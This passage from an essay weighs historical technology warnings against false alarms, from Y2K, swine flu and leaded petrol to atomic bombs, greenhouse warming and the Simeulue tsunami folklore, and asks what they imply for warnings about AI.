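Radio and comics are good examples for the sceptic. But Orben's claim that research came too slowly to guide policy doesn't imply that every worry was false. On her account, these arguments ended because people lost interest when something newer came along, not because evidence settled them. Radio plays probably did most children no lasting harm, but we can't infer this from the fact that parents stopped worrying about them. Waiting for proof is also risky if the philosopher David Collingridge, whom Orben cites, is right that by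 the time a technology's bad effects become obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive.

### Machines and jobs

The fear that machines will leave people without work is older, and historians have studied it more closely. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces it among economists from the eighteenth century onwards. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands". David Ricardo, one of the most influential economists of his time, first thought that machinery benefited everybody, but said in 1821 that it was often very bad for workers.

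Mass unemployment did not follow mechanisation. Even the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, were less worried about it than their reputation suggests. In Nottingham they cared more about low wages and working practices, and in Lancashire the machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire were clearly trying to slow mechanisation.

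Mokyr and colleagues think it is well understood why the fear didn't come true. Early machines could do only a few of the things people did, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. They also led to industries that no economist of the time had imagined, so a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

Factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting after 1815, and most people who worked at home saw their incomes fall while factory wages rose. Factory workers did not do very well either. By one estimate, wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent higher than in the 1780s, and by many estimates it took longer than an average working lifetime for pay to catch up with what workers were producing. Whether the warnings about machines were right therefore depends on how they are worded. Machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment, but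 a great many people lost their trade to them and did not live to see the benefits.

Bolder versions of this fear recurred. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to displace workers faster than employers could find other work for them. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who thought 2 per cent of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people wanted within thirty years. In 2025 the economy still needed far more than 2 per cent of its workers.

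Mokyr and colleagues accept that the fear could eventually prove correct. The machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read, compare or make quick decisions. If later machines could, they wrote, it was "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different" for large parts of the labour market, although they added that other people had said the same many times before. AI systems can now do several of the things on their list, so the reason the fear was wrong in the past has partly gone, and the past false alarms are weaker evidence about the next case.

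### Famine and the millennium bug

*The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, is probably one of the most famous failed forecasts of the last century. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia probably killed a few million people that decade. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown even faster.

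New varieties of wheat and rice did much to prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted. Indian farmers started planting high-yielding wheat from Mexico a few years before his book came out, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled within a decade. Governments and foundations had paid for this work largely because they feared famine. The people who warned of famine unless farmers grew more food may well have been right, and then helped to prevent it. Ehrlich can't share the credit, because he said no crash programme would work.

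The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so in January 2000 a computer might take "00" to mean 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing such faults, while some commentators predicted long power cuts and bank failures. Very little went wrong when the date changed.

Many of the programmers who worked on the Y2K bug say it caused little disruption because they had fixed it in time. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that Italy, South Korea and many small businesses did far less and got through almost as smoothly. Comparing places that took different levels of precaution is the right kind of test, but the result isn't conclusive. Those who did little could use software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers, and some relied less on old computers.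 Some of the remaining faults also did harm. In Sheffield, the bug made a hospital computer miscalculate pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a Down's syndrome screening test.

The two sides of the Y2K dispute may be defending different claims. People who call Y2K a panic are usually thinking of a general collapse, which was probably never likely, since the least prepared countries did not come close to one. People who disagree are thinking of the repairs, which prevented most of the wrong bills, payslips and medical records that thousands of uncorrected faults would have caused.

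### Four ways a warning can turn out

These cases ended in different ways, and a list of panics usually treats them all as failures.

| What happened | Example | Does it count against the next warning? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm never came | Permanent mass unemployment in the nineteenth century | Yes |
| It came, and most people accepted it as a price worth paying | Handloom weavers lost their trade | No, the warning was right |
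| People prevented it | Many of the Y2K date faults | No |
| Nobody knows yet | Effects of social media on teenagers | Not yet |

People are most likely to forget the harms they now accept. In *The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, the blogger algon33 argues that in the examples a sceptic might give, the predicted harm usually arrived. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make educated people worse at reciting long poems from memory, as Socrates had warned. Divorce became more common after it was made easier, as opponents had predicted.

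algon33 thinks that most of these changes were worth it overall, but points out that this is a modern person's judgment, and that our ancestors might have thought our lives greatly impoverished. The essay also concedes that the warnings were not wholly correct. For instance, coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, but society survived.

This concession is more damaging than algon33 acknowledges. We will find very few false alarms if we count a warning as right whenever some mild version of it came true, but nearly all warnings will be false alarms if we count them as wrong whenever the wildest version failed, as sceptics tend to. Some of algon33's examples also need more evidence. For instance, algon33 states that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no figures.

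### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of early warnings that officials had ignored. Its editors also invited industry to submit examples of the opposite mistake, where a government had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist, but they received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner, who had already studied the question, took it up in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013. They asked how often the precautionary principle leads governments to act on false alarms. The principle is roughly that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of it.

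They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks, and ended up with 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had already published an earlier version of the analysis. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to pass two tests:

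1. Regulators suspected a risk and took action to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

For each case, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and finally at scientific journals if there was nothing better.

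| Verdict | Cases | Reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of people or nature being exposed to it | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Unregulated | 11 | An alarm, but no government action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
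| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The sceptic considered one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power, hair dye |
| Trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Passed both tests | Saccharin, the 1976 swine flu |

About a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks, and a little over a third were undecided. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored.

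The nitrites case shows how a harm that people prevented can end up on a list of panics. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, a rare but often fatal kind of food poisoning, but they can also form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block this reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the dangerous substances. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

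The four confirmed false alarms are an odd collection:

- **Southern corn leaf blight.** The Department of Agriculture arranged for extra maize to be planted in 1971, because it expected this crop disease to ruin much of the harvest. The disease did return, but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.
- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required a warning label on this sweetener, which causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it does not do so in people.
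- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve other irradiated foods. Reviews from the 1980s onwards found that such food was safe to eat.

Only saccharin and irradiation were fears of a technology. The others were fears of disease.

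### The swine flu that never came

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. They had a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Experts had several reasons to expect a deadly epidemic. New strains often appeared at a low level late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in about 1977. According to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Every earlier new strain had also caused a major epidemic.

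One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this option, though some members apparently considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans. He said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution".

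About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. By then they had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The flu did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries without such a programme, so the vaccine can't explain its absence.

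The alarm was false, but that doesn't make the decision foolish. Including lawsuits, the programme probably cost about $225 million. The 1968 flu pandemic, the milder of the previous two pandemics, had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6 per cent (225 ÷ 3,900), even without counting the deaths. A real vaccine would have prevented only part of the loss, so the actual threshold was higher. But Hansen and Tickner think the programme was not obviously an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

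### What the definition leaves out

The count of four out of 88 covers only false alarms that led to regulation, while sceptics are usually talking about fear, whether or not regulation followed. The claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer frightened people but led to no regulation, so it can't be one of the four. Neither can the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is a false alarm by any ordinary standard. That claim began with a study of 12 children. Several large studies then found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner list the scare as an unregulated alarm because governments kept recommending the vaccine.

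If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15. If all 32 undecided ones were false too, it would be 47 out of 88, or 53 per cent. This count is generous to the sceptic, since the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Even so, only slightly more than half of the cases would be false alarms, on a list made up entirely of cases somebody had already called false.

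Critics also dispute the verdicts. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied to the earlier version of the study that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, regulators often make worst-case assumptions about how much of a chemical people absorb, as a precaution. Cox said the researchers had treated such assumptions as true values, and some disputed statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. He argued that researchers using criteria like these could fail to find false alarms even if there were many.

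Some of the verdicts support him. The 28 real risks include the flavouring MSG, which American food regulators regard as generally safe. One reason given for not counting nuclear power as a false alarm is that its electricity is expensive, which is a fair objection but has nothing to do with whether people feared it too much. The standard of proof also makes it hard to classify anything as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had then classified only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer.

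The Scientific Alliance, in a commentary published by Cambridge Network, objected that "high confidence" was the researchers' subjective judgment and that their doubts about genetically modified crops looked more like activism than science. It also wrongly complained that they had called the vaccine scare undecided. They did call the mobile phone scare undecided, and the sceptics' position on it has grown stronger since 2013. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer.

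Hansen and Tickner accept that other people might classify the cases differently. They also suggest why so many real risks appeared on lists of false alarms. Leaked documents show that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to deny that their products were dangerous, whether or not they were. This may explain some of the 28 cases, but it isn't evidence about any particular one.

A deeper problem is that much of the list came from a few books and reports, several of them by critics of regulation. One source was an edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which, as its title indicates, collected scares already judged unfounded. The 88 cases include three claims about second-hand smoke but not the warning to smokers themselves, because hardly anyone calls that a false alarm. Scares so silly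 that nobody bothered to refute them had no chance of being listed either. The study is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings were false.

### Twenty-six out of twenty-six

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, got almost the opposite result when they studied similar past alarms to predict the outcome of the alarm over global warming. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript, describes how they collected 71 possible comparisons from the literature and from experts. They kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had backed a forecast that human effects on the environment would cause a human catastrophe, and people had called for strong action. By their count, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in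 20. Armstrong's article in The Washington Times (2013) names the fear of famine in the 1960s and the fear of global cooling in the 1970s among these cases.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked Green and Armstrong's method but not how they carried it out. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he checked the two cases he knew something about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, meaning that the effect went in the opposite direction. "Are they claiming that home radon exposure actually saves lives?" Gelman asked. The other case was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. He agreed that this was a false alarm, but thought it should have scored 0, for no effect.

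Hansen and Tickner class radon and mercury in fish as real risks. Green called mercury in fish a false alarm in a column for The Gazette, arguing that 74 per cent of Japanese women of childbearing age exceed the official "at risk" level without any sign of harm to the population's intelligence. Global warming is also one of Hansen and Tickner's 28 real risks, while Green called the alarm about it "the latest manifestation of a common social phenomenon".

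Green and Armstrong made the argument from recurrence with a written procedure and more examples than most people give. But the planet has kept warming since 2011, and 2024 was the hottest year then on record. They had a rule for choosing comparisons, which most people who make this argument lack, and they still counted a real danger as a false alarm.

### The warnings of 1948 to 1971

*True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), by the engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur, avoids part of this problem by using cases that another researcher had collected. It examines 31 health warnings about technologies such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Edward Lawless had listed them in 1977 as public controversies from 1948 to 1971, so Mazur could use decades of later research to judge them.

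*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a book review in the magazine *Resources*, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings examined in the book (58 per cent) were valid and 13 were not. Even if these were a random sample of all such warnings, 31 cases are so few that the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent.

Mazur also looked for signs that would have helped people tell true warnings from false ones at the time. True warnings more often reached the news as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution, and false ones as claims by officials or campaigners. Warnings from scientists working in the usual way were true more than twice as often as the others. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news was not already full of health threats.

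Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be true as ones that got routine coverage. In these cases, the hysteria around a claim was not evidence that it was false, though sceptics often treat it that way.

DDT was an exception to the pattern. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the warning famous, had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist, and people were already worried about other scares. These included the cranberry scare of 1959, over fruit that farmers had treated with a weedkiller, and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Resources calls the cranberry alarm false and the thalidomide alarm true. Hansen and Tickner list the cranberry case as undecided, so the number of false alarms again depends on whose classification is used.

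Mazur's signs would give mixed results for AI. Scientists at recognised institutions are among those giving warnings, but many of them do so in interviews and open letters instead of ordinary research papers, and the news is full of other worries about technology. As far as these sources show, nobody has tested the signs on new cases, and signs found by searching through 31 examples may not work on others.

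### The sample nobody has

| Count | How the cases were chosen | Warnings judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Alarms similar to the one over global warming | 0 of 26 |
| Mazur | Public controversies on an earlier researcher's list | 18 of 31 |
| Hansen and Tickner | Cases that somebody had called false | 28 of 88, or 28 of the 32 they marked as either real or false |

Applying Laplace's rule to these results gives a 4, 58 or 85 per cent chance that the next warning is true, using 28 of 32 for the last figure. The estimates differ partly because of disagreements about facts, as with radon, and partly because of how the researchers chose their cases. Better facts would not remove the differences caused by the choice of cases.

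A simple yes or no also hides how wrong a warning was. *Health Scares*, a review from 2023, observes that many scares grow out of a legitimate concern, and that the gap between perceived and actual risk sets them apart. For example, a ten-year American research programme on acid rain found damage to some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude, but not to most others. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk. Someone who remembers predictions that the forests would die might count the same findings as evidence of a false alarm.

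*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) mentions a larger collection of 100 risks. That collection was meant to show whether Europe or America regulated the risks more cautiously, not to measure how many of the warnings were true.

The sceptic needs a random sample of all warnings. To get one, researchers could pick random dates from several decades of newspapers and scientific journals and write down every warning of serious harm from a technology. Before looking up the outcome, they would record what people feared, how bad it was supposed to be and when it was expected to happen by. Other researchers would then have to decide which harms occurred, which ones people prevented and which are still unresolved.

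Even this would miss warnings that never reached print, such as an engineer's memo that a manager ignored. A reviewer of Mazur's book for the library magazine Choice noted that there was no comparable study of unheeded, unpublicised warnings that later proved true. There must also be thousands of baseless worries that nobody wrote down. Nobody knows which of these missing groups is larger, so anyone who says that nearly all past warnings failed, or that most of them came true, is guessing.

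## Which old fears proved right, and what set them apart?

Some people foresaw atomic bombs, the harm from lead in petrol, greenhouse warming and the danger of a tsunami off Sumatra. Others warned repeatedly of a pandemic before Covid-19. These cases show that old fears are sometimes right. But people pick them because they came true, so we can't use them to estimate how often old fears are right.

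Old fears that proved right can show what a correct warning looked like before anyone knew it was correct. Such warnings were often less impressive at the time than they seem in later accounts. The people who gave them got a lot wrong, and some of the people who dismissed the warnings had good reasons.

### A novel, a speech and a traffic light

In *The World Set Free*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1914) imagined a war in 1956 in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on Paris and Berlin. He took the science from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy and dedicated the novel to that book. Physicists already knew that radioactive elements hold enormous amounts of energy but release it very slowly. A professor in the novel shows his audience a bottle containing 14 ounces of uranium and says its atoms store at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Splitting every one of those atoms would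 actually release several times that much. The professor says nobody can speed up the release yet, but "we will". A reviewer for Scientific American wrote in May 1914 that Wells's account of the bomb "almost convinces one it exists".

The bomb in Wells's novel would not have worked. An airman sets it off by biting a stud, then throws it from his plane. It burrows into the ground and erupts like a small volcano, giving off half its energy in 17 days, half of what remains in the next 17, and so on. A real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells also expected the war to shock the world's rulers into forming a single government. In a 1921 preface, he admitted that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits".

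On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about recent progress in physics at a meeting in Leicester. He reminded his audience that Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible in the same city in 1907. He then wrongly claimed that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends Rutherford. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms with a new accelerator, and these used far more energy than they released. Europhysics News (2011) agrees that he was right about single reactions. But according to his biographer, he also told the meeting that we were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. He made that forecast about every possible method with evidence about only one.

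The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford didn't believe his own public dismissal of atomic energy. On this view, he saw that neutrons might release the energy, dreaded the weapons that would follow, and talked the idea down to delay them. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people might get hold of this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's theory is hard to test because Rutherford would have said the same things in public if he had meant them.

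Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was waiting at a traffic light when he thought of a way around Rutherford's objection. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If a neutron could split an atom of some element, and splitting released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on, without any more neutrons from outside. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have split nearly a kilogram of uranium.

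Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard's scheme at the time, as Blackett and the others did. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, he went through the patent on chain reactions that Szilard first applied for in 1934, and found neither a bomb nor a working reactor in it. In Szilard's main example, particles pass back and forth between carbon and beryllium, so each reaction sets off only one more. Some of these particles are pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, though Rutherford had speculated about them in 1920. Szilard also gave an example of a reaction that would double the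 number of neutrons, but it would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. He had named uranium and thorium as possible fuels in an earlier draft, but removed them.

The missing piece, nuclear fission, was discovered five years after the speech. In late 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, so he immediately saw that fission might sustain one. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, 12 years after Szilard's idea and 31 years after Wells's novel.

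Szilard came to think atomic bombs were possible because of what physicists had learned about neutrons, though people sometimes tell the story as one in which science fiction came true. He had read Wells's *The World Set Free* in 1932, but he regarded it as fiction and it didn't convince him that such bombs could be built. It did give him an idea of what they would do, which is why he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Yudkowsky's complaint about people who treat films as evidence doesn't apply to Szilard, because he used the novel to judge how bad a bomb would be and not how likely it was.

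It is still unclear whether Wells's larger fear was right. He thought that if the world stayed divided into sovereign states, science would bring disaster after disaster and perhaps destroy the human race. States with nuclear weapons have now avoided such a catastrophe for 81 years, either because his fear was mistaken or because they have been lucky.

### Lead in petrol

Engines of the early 1920s tended to "knock", which wasted power. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead in the petrol prevented the knocking. Lead was a well-known poison, and the first warning came in October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to an official at the US Public Health Service that the additive might be "a serious menace to the public health". Filling stations started selling leaded petrol the following February.

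In 1924 workers who made tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, began to hallucinate, and some died in straitjackets. At least 13 people died and more than 300 became psychotic. Workers called it "looney gas". Oil companies planned to dilute the additive about 1,000 to one in petrol. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought that spreading it so widely would still be a catastrophic mistake. Henderson (1925) complained in a letter that New York's health authorities had virtually approved the petrol, and pressed for an official commission to investigate.

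The companies replied that what had happened to people handling the pure substance was not evidence of what would happen to motorists. This was a fair point, because the dose matters with any poison and nobody had measured how a city full of exhaust would affect people. They also claimed there was no alternative, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false. General Motors' own researchers had already shown that adding alcohol to petrol worked.

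The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the companies suspended sales of leaded petrol. He then appointed a committee, which examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for further research. Sales resumed, and the industry paid for most of the research for decades afterwards. In discussing mad cow disease, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes the mistake of treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm", a description that also fits leaded petrol.

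Robert Kehoe, the best-known scientist on the industry's side, found lead in people who had never worked with it. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and that people could cope with it. But these people had already been exposed to lead from paint, pipes and food tins, so finding it in their bodies did not show that it was natural or safe. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.

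Measurements improved once countries began to phase out leaded petrol. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in lead used in petrol. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. That total depends on how well earlier studies separated the effects of lead from those of poverty, since poor children usually breathe in more lead. It is much more certain that lead harms children's brains at levels far below those that cause visible illness.

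*Ethyl lead gas history* reports that fifty years passed before scientists, courts or regulators had any influence on the use of lead in petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Henderson had correctly expected the harm to build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. But he and his allies mainly feared the kind of lead poisoning doctors could already recognise. Most of the damage turned out to be slight in each person and spread over hundreds of millions of people, so anyone who had looked for widespread insanity among motorists in 1935 would have called the warning a false alarm.

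### A warming that its discoverers welcomed

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide. Sunlight passes through the gas and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this and sends part of it back down. Arrhenius also realised that warmer air would hold more water vapour, which traps heat too and would add to the warming.

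Svante Arrhenius concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by as much as "9 degrees", according to EBSCO's *Callendar Connects Industry with Increased Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. This figure must be in Fahrenheit, which makes it about 5 °C. Today's best estimate is about 3 °C, so his result was impressively close for a calculation done by hand in the 1890s, partly from measurements of infrared radiation from the moon.

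His timescale was much less accurate. Archer and Pierrehumbert report in *The Sky is Rising!* (2011) that he expected the doubling to take 1,000 years. At a steady rate, carbon dioxide would have risen by about 13 per cent between 1896 and 2026. It has risen by about 45 per cent, because people burn far more coal, oil and gas than in his day.

These two mistakes partly cancel out. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so Arrhenius's own figures imply

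5 °C × log₂(1.13) ≈ 0.9 °C

of warming by now. The planet has warmed by roughly 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century. If we judged him only on the temperature, he would look like a better forecaster than he was.

Other scientists soon rejected the theory. In 1900 Knut Ångström passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and found that changing the amount of gas made little difference. It seemed that the carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed all the radiation it could. Ångström's measurement was fairly good, but he mistakenly treated the whole atmosphere as one layer. Heat escapes to space from high, thin air, where extra carbon dioxide still has an effect. Many scientists also assumed that the oceans would quickly soak up whatever carbon dioxide people emitted.

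Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the theory in 1938 that adding carbon dioxide to the air warms the Earth. He compared measurements from about 1900 and 1935 and found that carbon dioxide had risen. Sciencebase's *The Callendar Effect* reports his calculation that this should have warmed the Earth by 0.003 °C a year over the previous half-century. Records from 200 weather stations showed warming of about 0.005 °C a year.

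Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, checked Callendar's temperatures against recent reconstructions and found they agree remarkably well. He probably misread the cause of the warming, though. Archer and Pierrehumbert say human influence did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s, so most of the warming Callendar noticed may have had nothing to do with coal. He also assumed that emissions would stay constant, which made his forecasts of carbon dioxide far too low. But he understood that carbon dioxide would build up in the air because the deep ocean mixes very slowly. According to Physics Today's *Guy Callendar*, his paper attracted little notice at the time.

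Observed warming proved Arrhenius right after about 80 years and Callendar right after about 40. But neither man feared it. Both thought a little warming would do no harm, and Arrhenius looked forward to milder weather in cold countries. He was wrong not to worry, and he made that mistake partly because he underestimated how fast the climate would change.

Greenhouse warming is an odd but useful example of an old fear, because Arrhenius believed in it without finding it frightening. A sceptic therefore can't explain his belief by saying that frightening claims are easy to believe. People became alarmed much later, when they had better figures for how fast the change was coming and what it would do.

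### The song about the wave

On 4 January 1907 a tsunami struck Simeulue, an island off the west coast of Sumatra. Martin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessment of the 1907 Sumatra "Tsunami Earthquake"*, found records of at least 1,818 deaths there. The survivors called the wave *smong*, and told their children to run to the hills if the sea drew back after a strong earthquake. Families passed this warning on in bedtime stories and songs.

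Nearly 98 years later, on 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck just north of the island. *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that waves more than 10 metres high reached the village of Langi within ten minutes after the shaking stopped. No official warning could have arrived in time. People ran, and the tsunami killed seven of about 83,000 islanders. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026) also gives a later official count of 44 deaths, but this may include people who died in another earthquake the following March.

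Simeulue's province, Aceh, had 129,775 confirmed deaths and 38,786 people missing. Together, the dead and missing were about one in 25 of the province's roughly four million people, compared with about one in 12,000 on Simeulue. The World's *Some people on Indonesia's Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024) says that almost one in five people died in Aceh, but that can be true only of the worst-hit parts of the coast.

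The comparison exaggerates how much the stories helped. Most islanders live in the south, where the waves averaged only about three metres, and much of the mainland coast is flat, with no hills nearby. But three-metre waves still destroyed entire villages on Simeulue, and would have killed many more people if the villagers had stayed at home.

Individual cases support this. PreventionWeb's *How a century old local story saved thousands of lives* describes a man from Simeulue who was elsewhere that day and shouted "Smong!" at the people around him. They didn't know the word and looked at him as if he were mad, and many of them died within the hour. On Teupah, a smaller island in the same district, a man who had moved from Nias had heard about the smong from his neighbours but didn't believe it. When everyone else ran uphill, he walked down to the shore to see whether the story was true, and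 survived by climbing a coconut tree. The 1907 wave behind the story had also killed as many as 370 people on Nias, but nobody in his family had taught him about it.

The islanders' rule has a serious flaw, because a tsunami can follow weak shaking. Martin and colleagues worked out from old newspapers and seismograph records that two large earthquakes struck in 1907, about 53 minutes apart. The first shook the ground weakly but caused the tsunami. The second, which came after the wave, shook Nias so violently that people could not stay on their feet. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* explains that people later merged the two earthquakes into one. An islander who waited for violent shaking before running might therefore have died in the tsunami the story describes. Martin and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the legend, because another earthquake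 like the first could strike.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Grounds for the warning | Why people dismissed or ignored it | Years until events confirmed it | What the early accounts got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Energy measured in radioactive elements, then the idea of a chain reaction | Known methods used more energy than they released, and nobody knew a suitable element | 31 from Wells, 12 from Szilard | How the bomb would work and what governments would do |
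| Leaded petrol | A known poison and dying workers | Companies said diluted lead was harmless and had no substitute | About 50 | The harm was mostly too slight to notice in one person |
| Greenhouse warming | Carbon dioxide absorbs heat | Scientists thought the effect had reached its limit, or that the sea would absorb the gas | About 80 from Arrhenius, 40 from Callendar | How fast it would happen and whether people would welcome it |
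| Smong | Memory of the 1907 wave | Most people elsewhere had never heard of it | 98 | Violent shaking doesn't always come first |

Of the four, only the Simeulue tradition was trusted because it was old, and that trust was justified because the tradition recorded a real event. If no wave had ever struck the island, its people would hardly have had songs about running from one, or graves marked "1907". In Bayesian terms, the story was strong evidence of the danger because it was far more likely to exist if the danger was real. The faults under the sea were also still there, so another wave could strike.

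Stories about rebellious machines don't record a real rebellion. Neither Frankenstein's creature nor the golem ever existed. Someone who cites Simeulue to show that old stories are a reliable guide to AI would have to identify the event those stories record.

The other three cases did not depend on memory. In each, somebody explained how the effect would happen and named something others could measure, such as the number of neutrons an atom releases when it splits, the lead in blood, or the carbon dioxide in the air. When people finally took these measurements, it mattered very little who had been frightened or had read Wells.

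But a warning can have a mechanism and figures behind it and still be false. People who worried about saccharin could point to rats with bladder cancer, and Ehrlich had figures for population and food. Four successes can't show that these features separate true warnings from false ones, because nobody has checked how many false alarms had them too. A measurable claim does give people a way to end the argument. Researchers could settle whether saccharin caused cancer in humans by studying people who used it, but they could not have tested a general feeling that sweeteners were unnatural.

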